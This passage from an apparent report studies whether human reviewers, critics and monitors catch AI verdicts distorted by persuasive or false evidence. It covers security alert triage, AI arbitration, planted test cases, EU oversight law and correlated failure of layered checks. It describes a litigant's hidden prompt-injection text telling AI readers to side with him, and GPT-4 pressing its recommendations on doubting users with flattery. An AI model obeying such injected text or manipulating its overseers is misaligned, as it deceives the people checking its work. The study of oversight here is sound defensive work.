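If reviewers average three minutes a case, 1,000 cases take 50 hours, more than a working week for one person. If they read only the cases the system escalates, and it escalates 184 of the 1,000, as AIDA did in its main test, they need 9.2 hours. Nobody then reads the other 816 cases, which include every false clearance.

At AIDA's error rate, about six of the 816 would be attacks. In the test itself, AIDA missed seven. Tsegai and colleagues report that it missed only three of the 220 alerts from the two most common kinds of scan, but all three from a rarer scan, which looks for the services a machine offers, and one of the two about attempts to gain greater privileges on a machine. These numbers are too small to establish what AIDA tends to miss. Still, analysts who read only its escalations would have seen nearly every alert from the common scans and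 none from the rarer one. They might have found the attack anyway, because other alerts from it did reach them. Reviewers usually have no such second chance to catch a false insurance claim.

The table compares four schemes at three minutes a case. The last column counts the missed attacks that a person would read, and that person would catch fewer than this number.

| Scheme, for 1,000 cases | Cases read | Hours | Missed attacks read (of about 6) |
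|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 1,000 | 50 | 6 |
| Escalated cases only | 184 | 9.2 | 0 |
| A random 184 of the 1,000 | 184 | 9.2 | about 1 |
| Escalated cases and a random tenth of the rest | 266 | 13.3 | about 0.6 on average |

Persuasion can make the escalated-only scheme look as if it is improving to an operator who tracks only the reviewers' workload. If innocent explanations led the system to close 20 more attacks, reviewers would receive 164 cases, finish an hour sooner and see none of those 20 attacks.

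A random sample catches few false clearances, but it can show roughly how many there are, and a persuader can't predict which cases it will include. Narrowing the estimate takes time, though. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 82 closed cases, the true rate of false clearances could still be as high as 3.7%, or about 30 of the 816. After ten such batches with no errors, the upper limit falls to about three in every 816.

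Three minutes may also be too short. The analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study took a median of 11.5 minutes per alert, though this includes interruptions and the assistant's running time. The fastest of the three regular users had a median of 7.6 minutes. At that speed, 1,000 cases would take 127 hours, and 50 hours would cover about 395.

An operator with 50 hours and 1,000 cases would therefore probably do better to review 395 of them properly than to give each case three minutes. The 184 escalated cases come first. Most of the remaining time should go to clearances that rest mainly on material from an interested party. A program can find these using the labels on the evidence. The critic specified earlier should already have blocked the worst of them, but it relies on the same labels. Part of the time should therefore go to a random sample, in case some labels are wrong.

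### The AI Arbitrator

Reviewing every case is more affordable when there are few of them and each is worth a lot of money. Commercial arbitration, in which two parties agree to let a private judge settle their dispute, is a good example. The American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, has an AI system that drafts awards for a human arbitrator. It started with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and both parties have to opt in. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page gives the fullest account of the process:

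1. Each party submits a position statement containing its claims and arguments, along with its evidence and the law it relies on.
2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm the summaries or edit them.
3. The AI then summarises the whole case, including each side's position and the key issues, and adds a timeline. The parties can comment on this for the human arbitrator.
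4. The AI prepares summaries of the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit them. It then analyses the issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts a proposed award. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from October 2025, the draft cites the record.
6. The arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it as needed, and signs and issues the award.

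A party's arguments enter at the first three steps. They belong there, since arbitration consists of each side trying to persuade the judge, and the opponent has a reason to expose their weak points. The edits and comments need more care because a party that "corrects" a summary can also shift its emphasis, and both the AI's later analysis and the arbitrator's reading may start from the altered version.

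The parties see neither the analyses of the key issues nor the draft award. If the AI accepts a bad argument at step 4, the opponent who could best explain the flaw won't find out until the award is final, so only the arbitrator is in a position to catch the mistake. The arbitrator can edit the issues at step 4 before the AI analyses them, which is useful because it lets a person settle what the questions are. But the published process has no step at which the arbitrator records a likely outcome before reading the AI's draft.

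The American Arbitration Association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Neither these two accounts of the process nor the association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026) gives a figure for how often arbitrators change the drafts. That figure would be worth publishing, but it would be hard to interpret alone, because arbitrators who changed 5% of drafts might have received excellent drafts or might hardly have read them.

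### What security analysts did with an AI's drafts

Banstola and colleagues did publish how often people changed an AI's drafts. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in the university's security centre during a 14-month study and built the assistant around the centre's routine. When given an alert, the assistant searched the logs, looked up the addresses and devices involved, and drafted the report an analyst would otherwise have written. It could read records but not change anything, and an analyst made every final decision. Six analysts used it on 108 alerts from late April to the end of July 2026.

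Analysts reused the draft's text in whole or in part in the final report for 98 of the 108 alerts (91%), including 35 drafts that they used word for word. They tended to keep a draft nearly whole or write their own report rather than edit part of it. They were more willing to change the draft's conclusions, filing the same verdict in 72 cases (67%) and removing its recommended action in 34. A high rate of copied text is therefore poor evidence that people have accepted the draft's judgement.

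The table shows how the verdicts changed. Some of its figures follow from the published totals.

| Verdict in the AI's draft | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Of the 36 changes, 34 moved the verdict towards harmless. Many of these changes were probably right. In 15 of the 26 cases that went from uncertain to benign, the alert was about a type of network tunnel that looks suspicious on its own but is normal at a university, where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no way to look it up.

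The AI and the analyst disagreed outright in seven cases. Each time, the AI had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the alert as benign. Only one was a clear mistake by the AI. A computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a user's internet address, and the alert included a link about malware known to use such services. The AI took the link as evidence that the malware was on the computer. The researchers regard the other six as judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give a sender's clean reputation when its traffic matched a known attack pattern. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the analysts saw nothing left to do.

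The first row of the table matters most for false clearances. The analysts agreed all 38 times the AI proposed "benign". Those alerts may well have been harmless, but nobody re-examined them independently, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's reasoning had influenced the analysts. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the AI. The study therefore can't show whether they would have noticed a false clearance.

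The study does show that analysts checked some of the assistant's output. In one case, the assistant named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered this by asking where it had come from. Analysts used the assistant on only three alerts in the first four weeks. After it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted, they used it on 105 alerts in two months. The researchers conclude that people adopt such a tool when they can verify its work quickly.

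These findings concern ordinary errors. The study included no persuader, who could exploit the same habits. A screenshot proves that a record exists and that the model didn't invent it, but if an attacker wrote the text in the record, the screenshot gives the attacker's story the authority of an official source. Local knowledge has a similar weakness. Analysts know from experience that tunnels are usually harmless, so an attacker can benefit from making an intrusion look like a student's tunnel.

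### Planting cases with known verdicts

An operator can test whether reviewers notice false clearances by deliberately adding some to the cases they review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes two precedents from US regulation. The airport security agency projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds to measure how many they spot. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review what AI monitoring systems flag at AI companies.

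The operator's persuasion test is a good source of planted cases. It produces bad cases that the first model cleared after reading persuasive text, along with the persuaded model's explanations, so reviewers can see what a real persuaded verdict would look like. The set should also include ordinary mistakes and sound cases that the AI wrongly rejected, or reviewers may learn that every planted case is a false clearance. It should include omissions too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in psychology papers, and the seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. People may find omissions just as hard to spot, and a critic that missed one will have left no objection to warn the reviewer.

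Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted cases, and the software has to intercept the reviewer's decisions on those cases so that they have no real effect. Each planted case also needs checking in advance. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts rated twelve teaching videos on ten qualities, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores in view. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They later discarded eight of these, for example because the experts' own ratings didn't establish a clear right answer. Otherwise they would have counted some reasonable judgements as lapses of attention.

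The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. They marked disagreement with the 26 remaining errors 44% of the time, and with the AI's correct scores 10% of the time. Testing reviewers requires both figures, as testing a critic does. Experts caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones, so an operator who planted only large errors could overestimate how well reviewers perform. The experts also seldom changed their own scores, whether the AI's score was wrong or correct, so noticing an error does not always mean acting on it. For verdicts, a planted case should therefore count as caught only if the reviewer's final decision is right.

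Planting twenty cases in every 1,000 would add an hour of work at three minutes each, but would give only a rough result. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Combining results from several months or reviewers would narrow the range. The results would probably still overstate everyday performance, as Pistillo and colleagues warn, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted cases should therefore arrive at irregular times and look like the rest of the queue.

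### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article defines as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

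These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to the industry association Leaseurope.

Reviewers who know about automation bias may still succumb to it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness. They also note that Article 14 places the awareness duty on the provider that builds the system, while the bias arises in the organisation that uses it, where working conditions can contribute. A separate article does require that organisation to choose competent reviewers. Enforcement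 is also difficult, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on the AI usually requires knowing the right answer, which planted cases would supply.

Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for policing and border control. This is much closer to independent review than anything the article requires for other systems.

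Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The article doesn't define how much a human reviewer must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

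An Arizona health insurance law, HB 2175, is more specific about what the reviewer has to do. It took effect in July 2026 and covers insurers' refusals to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. A medical director must review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This summary comes from Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the healthcare company CureIS. The law protects patients from wrongful refusals, but the duty as Knight describes it doesn't apply when a persuasive but false claim leads the AI to recommend payment.

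### When a signature is not a review

Knight describes how a large insurer might handle thousands of AI recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the complex cases, glance at the rest for irregularities and approve the whole batch. The system records a name and a time for each case, so every case is recorded as reviewed by a person. But a reviewer who signs 1,000 verdicts in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, which isn't enough to open the evidence, let alone check who wrote it.

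A signature proves that a person with the right role approved the result, but not that they read the evidence or could have reached a different conclusion. Even a careful process with several signatures can fail this way. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer filed a document citing court decisions that didn't exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, and the error was discovered only on appeal. Each signatory may have assumed that somebody else had looked up the decisions.

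The log described earlier is better evidence because it shows what the reviewer concluded before seeing the AI's verdict and which record they based their decision on. Reviewers can still fill in these entries mechanically, by writing "clear" every time and citing the first record on the screen, but those who do will also clear the planted attacks.

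## Whether human reviewers catch a persuaded verdict

Even a reviewer with enough time, knowledge and authority may accept a verdict reached through persuasion, depending largely on what they read. Some reviewers read the persuader's own material, such as an attacker's text in a security log or a party's written argument. Others read only the AI's explanation, which may repeat the persuader's account. Reviewers who work in a chat window can also question the AI, which may then argue for its verdict.

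A direct test would let a persuader mislead a model, show the resulting verdicts to one group of reviewers, and compare their decisions with those of a group that reviewed the same cases without the persuasion. The published experiments don't do this. In most of them, the AI was wrong without anyone having misled it. In those with deliberately misleading advice, the researchers wrote or altered the AI's advice themselves.

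### Reading the persuader's own material

Persuaders can now get help from AI systems that argue very well. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The preprint did not test case review, and its results may not carry over, because a reviewer can check the argument against a file, whereas somebody deciding whether to donate mostly has just the request.

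Experiments on *consultancy* are slightly more relevant. A single adviser, either a person or a model, argues unopposed to a judge for one answer, and researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and reports that judges in the 2024 debate study by Khan and colleagues agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. A judge who always agreed would be right only half the time, so a more convincing adviser moves the judge's accuracy towards chance. Khan and colleagues used both people and models as judges, so the result may not describe human reviewers well.

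In a Connecticut court case, people caught an attempt to influence an AI, though it used instruction injection rather than persuasion. A plaintiff representing himself in a dispute over access to health records used tiny white text to hide instructions in his filings for any AI reading them to side with him. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* reports that a court worker noticed odd spacing in two of the filings.

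Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* summarises a decision of 6 August 2026 in which the judge had no AI verdict to review, because Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review or decide filings. The judge read a printed copy of the plaintiff's motion and denied it. He then took away the plaintiff's right to file electronically, because trying to influence an AI with hidden text was improper even though it failed. He cited a May 2026 ruling in which a Brazilian labour court punished lawyers for hiding similar text aimed at an AI tool that the court did use. National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It* adds that the judge used AI tools himself while preparing his decision and checked their work.

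The case is weak evidence that people catch persuasion, because the clue was the layout. A persuasive account appears in ordinary type, contains no command and leaves no odd gaps on the page. The court's reasoning is more useful. The court compared the hidden text to a private message to a judge, which the other side can neither see nor answer. A security alert has no opposing party to answer it, so only the critic and the reviewer can expose a false claim.

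### Reading only the AI's explanation

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (*When AI Persuades*, 2026) tested whether a good explanation makes people trust a wrong answer. They recruited 205 adults from a US university and an online work platform, and gave each 40 exam-style questions from fields such as medicine, business and law. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation supporting it. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

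Participants gave the explanation as their reason about 65% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. When they did, their trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. The 95% range for the difference, calculated from the published statistics, is roughly −0.04 to 0.16 points, so people who relied on the explanation could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who relied on their own knowledge did much better, averaging 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones, but participants gave this reason for only a fifth of the wrong answers.

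The result is less alarming than it looks. An average of 4.5 is barely above the middle of the scale, so participants were lukewarm about both kinds of answer. People who knew enough to spot a mistake would often have given their own knowledge as the reason, which excludes them from the main comparison. Participants also only rated their trust and didn't have to accept or reject anything, so the experiment doesn't measure how often reviewers would catch a false clearance.

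Reviewers may be more at risk on hard questions, where trust in wrong answers was about a point higher than on easy ones. Participants trusted wrong answers most when the explanation resembled neutral, expert writing. Flattery and emotional appeals were usually less effective, so a reviewer who watches for obvious pressure may miss the more persuasive explanations. Trust also fell after participants spotted several wrong answers and recovered after a run of right ones. Most verdicts in a working queue are right, so reviewers may be at their most trusting when they reach one that resulted from persuasion.

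This experiment mainly compares right and wrong answers that both had explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations added. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, report a trial with 111 medical students that included a group given no explanations. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanations.

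Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* compares how AI explanations affected diagnoses by laypeople and physicians. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale.

*Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* (Hudes, 2026), a medRxiv preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a much larger effect on physicians. In the study, 225 physicians read cases about critically ill neurological patients, along with AI advice. They made harmful decisions 49.4% of the time when the researchers had deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, and 2.0% of the time when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation.

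The 47-point gap probably overstates the effect of the manipulation. Sound advice helps physicians avoid harm, so without any advice they would presumably have made harmful decisions more than 2% of the time. A comparison group with no AI would show how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much from the loss of good advice. Hudes also doesn't describe what reasoning, if any, accompanied the steered advice, so the physicians may have been responding to a persuasive explanation or just to a confident recommendation.

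The number of people who spot an attack is a poor measure of how well review works. Almost nobody noticed the manipulation, yet about half of the targeted decisions were not harmful. Physicians can reject bad advice on medical grounds without suspecting that somebody planted it. Similarly, a reviewer can overturn a false clearance because the evidence doesn't support it, without noticing that the AI was persuaded.

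The two groups of physicians may have behaved differently because their cases differed. An attacker who chooses which decision to target can look for one where the harmful option seems reasonable, and critical care probably has many such decisions. Operators shouldn't assume from the Columbia result that expert reviewers are a reliable defence.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

The review procedure described earlier lets a reviewer answer "undecided". Experiments by Valerio Capraro and colleagues suggest that people are much less likely to give this kind of answer once an AI offers advice. IBM Think reports that the researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and allowed participants to decline to answer. Participants working alone declined 36% of the time, while those who could consult an AI declined 6% of the time.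 In a second experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Across the experiments, participants without AI answered correctly 27.5% of the time and those with AI 9.2%, while confidence rose by a factor of 2.5. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show the usual effect of consulting an AI. It is more informative that "I don't know" answers nearly disappeared, because the questions were obscure and doubt was reasonable.

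A persuader tries to create cases in which the AI is wrong, so choosing questions that the AI fails is a less serious flaw here than it would be in a study of everyday AI use. The stakes and the people differ more from those in human review. The participants were answering film trivia for little or no money, and they had no file to consult. The work has also not yet been peer reviewed.

### When a wrong answer has a citation

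*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how 46 physicians changed their answers after seeing a model's advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. But when a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer about 35% of the time.

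The rates were very different when the model's advice came with a supporting citation. The last row of the table gives *selectivity* (the difference between the rows above it), the same measure used earlier for models.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong answer | 34% | 77% |
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 8% | 65% |
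| Selectivity | 26 points | 12 points |

Citations made physicians more willing to accept both correct and wrong advice, and worse at telling the two apart. Suppose a reviewer working alone would catch 80 of 100 false clearances. At these rates, the reviewer would catch about 74 after reading wrong advice without a citation, but only 28 if the advice had one.

The physicians had some reason to trust citations. Judging from the overall rates, about 70% of the correct advice in these disagreements had a supporting citation, compared with about half of the wrong advice. But a citation is no longer evidence that the model is right if the persuader can write the cited document, as the attacker does in a security log.

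With only 46 physicians, the exact rates are uncertain. Even before the researchers split the cases by whether the advice cited a source, the 95% range for resisting wrong advice ran from 51% to 78%. The cited and uncited advice also concerned different questions, which may explain part of the gap. The model's errors were ordinary, and nobody had planted the citations.

### Arguing with the AI while checking it

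A reviewer who doubts a verdict may ask the AI to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees did this with GPT-4. They had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics in its favour. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. After more questions, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

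The consultants' own prompts explain part of this pattern. Many asked for clarification or justification, and a reply with more supporting figures is a normal answer to such a request. The apologies and flattery are harder to explain this way. The study describes how the model argued, but it had no comparison group that checked the same recommendations outside the chat, so it can't show how many wrong recommendations the consultants accepted because of those arguments. It also used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

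The finding seems to conflict with the persuasion tests described earlier, in which models often dropped correct answers under pressure. The difference may be that in those tests the user or another model argued for a particular alternative, whereas a consultant who asks for justification gives the model only its own conclusion to agree with. Both reactions are a problem for a reviewer. If the model defends its verdict, the reviewer gets more of the persuader's story, and if it changes the verdict, it may only be following the reviewer's own suggestion.

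Recchia and colleagues tested conversation more formally with 192 people recruited online, who answered two-option questions that needed specialist knowledge they were unlikely to have. Participants could discuss each question with a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of the questions right, and the researchers told them it was usually but not always right. They stated how likely each answer was before and after the conversation. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

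Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The share of questions the model got right helps explain this. If a quarter of its answers are wrong, a 12-point gain on those questions raises overall accuracy by three points, and a four-point loss on the rest cancels it. An operator who mainly fears persuasion might still accept that trade-off, because the cases a persuader wins are among those the model gets wrong.

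Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from a more hopeful 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model beat both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to answer correctly. The longer conversations didn't necessarily cause the mistakes, since people probably talk longer about harder questions. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the original success came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model, rather than from cross-examining it. That strategy works well against ordinary error if the model is usually right, but it fails when somebody has persuaded the model to give a wrong verdict, because a reviewer who doesn't know the answer will accept that verdict.

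### People who overrule the AI

Experts can also reject a good deal of bad advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the records of 6,928 patients, the system's recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but it performed significantly worse in complex cases.

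The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians six of these complex decisions, with one of three kinds of advice. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the AI, they would have chosen it only 31.8% of the time. They selectively adapted the recommendations instead of accepting or rejecting them whole.

The experiment used decisions on which the AI was weak, so it is a good test of whether physicians can overcome poor advice. The 31.8% is the calculated score physicians would get if they always followed the AI, not the score of physicians working without it, so the comparison doesn't establish that the advice helped them. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice did worse, at 42.9%. A plain recommendation may give an expert something definite to disagree with. If so, making an AI's output vaguer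 could weaken human review.

Reviewers seem to add most when they are better than the AI at the case under review. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but beat both when the people were better than the AI. Reviewers could have that advantage over a persuaded AI if they know, or can look up, something the persuader didn't account for, but not if they have only the same misleading file.

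Experience on the job alone may not supply that knowledge. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. In two experiments, physicians treated these patients one after another and saw results showing that all were equally sensitive, but they struggled to learn this. Reviewers usually get much less feedback, and they may never learn that they approved a false clearance if it leaves no visible trace.

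### Remedies, and what they have faced

Almost no one has tested ways to protect human reviewers from deliberate persuasion. The closest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, who found that people who relied on their own knowledge trusted wrong answers less. But the researchers didn't assign knowledge at random, and knowing a subject would also help people reject a wrong answer with a poor explanation. The finding is a reason to choose expert reviewers, but it doesn't prove that expertise protects them from persuasion in particular.

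NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial that tested trained physicians against deliberate errors in AI advice, though not against a persuader who argues back. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice for one group, which did significantly worse than the group with error-free advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the average difference between the groups understates the effect on those who did.

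The course therefore didn't make the physicians immune. It may still have helped them, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. General lessons about AI may also be the wrong training. The consulting study recommends teaching people to recognise a model's persuasive tactics, but it didn't test that advice. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that the explanations people trust most contain few recognisable tactics.

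Studies have tested the other remedies only against ordinary AI errors. One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's verdict. The 46 physicians in the citation study first answered without the model, but they abandoned 65% of their correct answers when wrong advice came with a supporting citation. The teaching experts who rated videos before seeing an AI's altered scores mostly kept their own ratings. These results suggest that deciding first doesn't guarantee that reviewers will keep a correct answer, but they can't show how much it helps, because neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's verdict first.

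In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared ways for 70 clinicians to work with AI on diagnoses. A trial like this can show which order of work gives better diagnoses with an honest, imperfect assistant, but not which order best withstands a persuader, because persuaders make the AI wrong on cases of their choosing.

The film questions provide a better argument for deciding first. In the final experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, and participants still became much less willing to say "I don't know". If undecided reviewers have to say so before they see the advice, the log at least records their doubt.

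Explanations that are easy to check have a similarly mixed record. Security analysts used their AI assistant far more after it began attaching screenshots, but that doesn't show that they caught more of its errors. The citation study suggests that visible support can make people less careful. Labels showing who could have written each source might counter this, but nobody has measured whether reviewers take notice of them.

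The consulting study's researchers recommend that reviewers do their own research away from the chat, but such research can leave people more confident in wrong answers. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. One group also received structured guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its answers. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

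Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, is a likely reason. People who have just read a detailed answer tend to search for what it mentions and find pages that agree with it. A reviewer's instructions should therefore name a record that could contradict the verdict, such as the maintenance register in the security case, and not just ask the reviewer to verify it. The same reasoning applies to presenting arguments for both answers, which did help people when the model was wrong.

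Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, ran a randomised trial of a behavioural nudge with 72 physicians trained in AI. The nudge was meant to make physicians match their scrutiny to the accuracy of each recommendation. This is sensible for ordinary errors, because some kinds of case are known to be harder for the model. But a persuader can make the model get an easy case wrong, and a reviewer who scrutinises easy cases less would be more likely to miss that error.

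In three experiments using the film questions, Capraro and colleagues paid participants for correct answers, penalised wrong ones and gave nothing for declining. With these incentives, participants sought or followed the AI's advice less often and answered more accurately. In two of the experiments they were also more willing to decline, but people with access to the AI still said "I don't know" far less often than people without it. An operator can apply the same idea by penalising reviewers for wrong verdicts of either kind and neither rewarding nor penalising "undecided".

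## Testing the whole chain against persuasion

Separate tests of a model, a critic and a human reviewer can't show how many bad cases get past all three, because the layers may fail on the same cases.

### From separate miss rates to a joint one

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the first model misses 40% of bad cases, the critic 30% and the human reviewer 40%, and a case stays rejected once any of them flags it. If their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is the product of the three:

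0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.048, or 4.8%

Now suppose a quarter of the bad cases come with a story so plausible that it fools each layer 90% of the time. To keep the same averages, each layer must do better on the remaining cases. The first model's miss rate on those, *q*, follows from its average:

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × *q* = 0.4, so *q* = (0.4 − 0.225) / 0.75 ≈ 0.233

The reviewer's rate on those cases is also 0.233, and the critic's is (0.3 − 0.225) / 0.75 = 0.1. If misses are independent within each group, the results are:

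| Bad cases | Share | First model misses | Critic misses | Reviewer misses | Pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a plausible story | 25% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 72.9% |
| Others | 75% | 23.3% | 10% | 23.3% | 0.5% |
| All | 100% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 18.6% |

The last figure is 0.25 × 0.729 + 0.75 × 0.0054 ≈ 0.186. Nearly four times as many bad cases get through as before, yet a tester who measured each layer separately would record the same three miss rates. Those rates are compatible with any joint miss rate from zero to 30%.

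The difference comes from which cases reach the later layers. In the second example, the critic misses 30% of all bad cases but 55% of those the first model has already cleared. The reviewer misses 85% of the cases that got past both the first model and the critic. Testing the critic or the reviewer on a fresh sample of bad cases will therefore make them look much better than they are in the chain.

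Some designs still assume that their defensive layers fail independently. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), for example, calculates the chance of missing an attack by multiplying the layers' miss rates.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested this assumption on checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. The checks were a set of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in the action's text, and four language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

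| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently, while the two judges often failed together. Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate:

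*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. In the invented example, *g* is about 0.363, so the three overlapping layers are equivalent to ln 0.186 / ln 0.363 ≈ 1.7 independent layers.

The overlap doesn't prove that the judges reason alike, since some actions may be hard for any judge. Yang estimates that difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method. The rules are also less reliable than the table suggests. They missed 52.9% of the bad actions in a collection drawn from areas they weren't written for. Yang also didn't include an adaptive attacker, who could write an action that matches none of the rules.

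A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that three judges together had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the bad actions, but for each group of three judges, it caught two or three that the group had missed.

Two AI checkers can both miss every defect. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two OpenAI models reviewed 24 case files about computer networks, each with one visible defect, such as an outdated record. Both models accepted all 24. A simple program rejected all 24 and accepted six clean files, but the researchers had written it to detect those defects. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that using different models reduces shared errors, but that reviewers also need something outside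 the work to check it against.

An operator can't assume that a human reviewer will fail on different cases from a model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that in breast cancer screening, lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a person's independence from a model needs to be measured, and that badly organised review can easily destroy it. A persuader increases the risk of shared failure, because every layer may read the same false story or take it from an earlier layer.

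### A persuader against a complete alert-sorting system

Canale comes closest to testing a whole chain against a persuader. It measures how many attacks are *erased*. An attack is erased when the model closes every alert about it, so nothing reaches an analyst. This is a better measure than the number of alerts closed, because one attack can set off several alerts.

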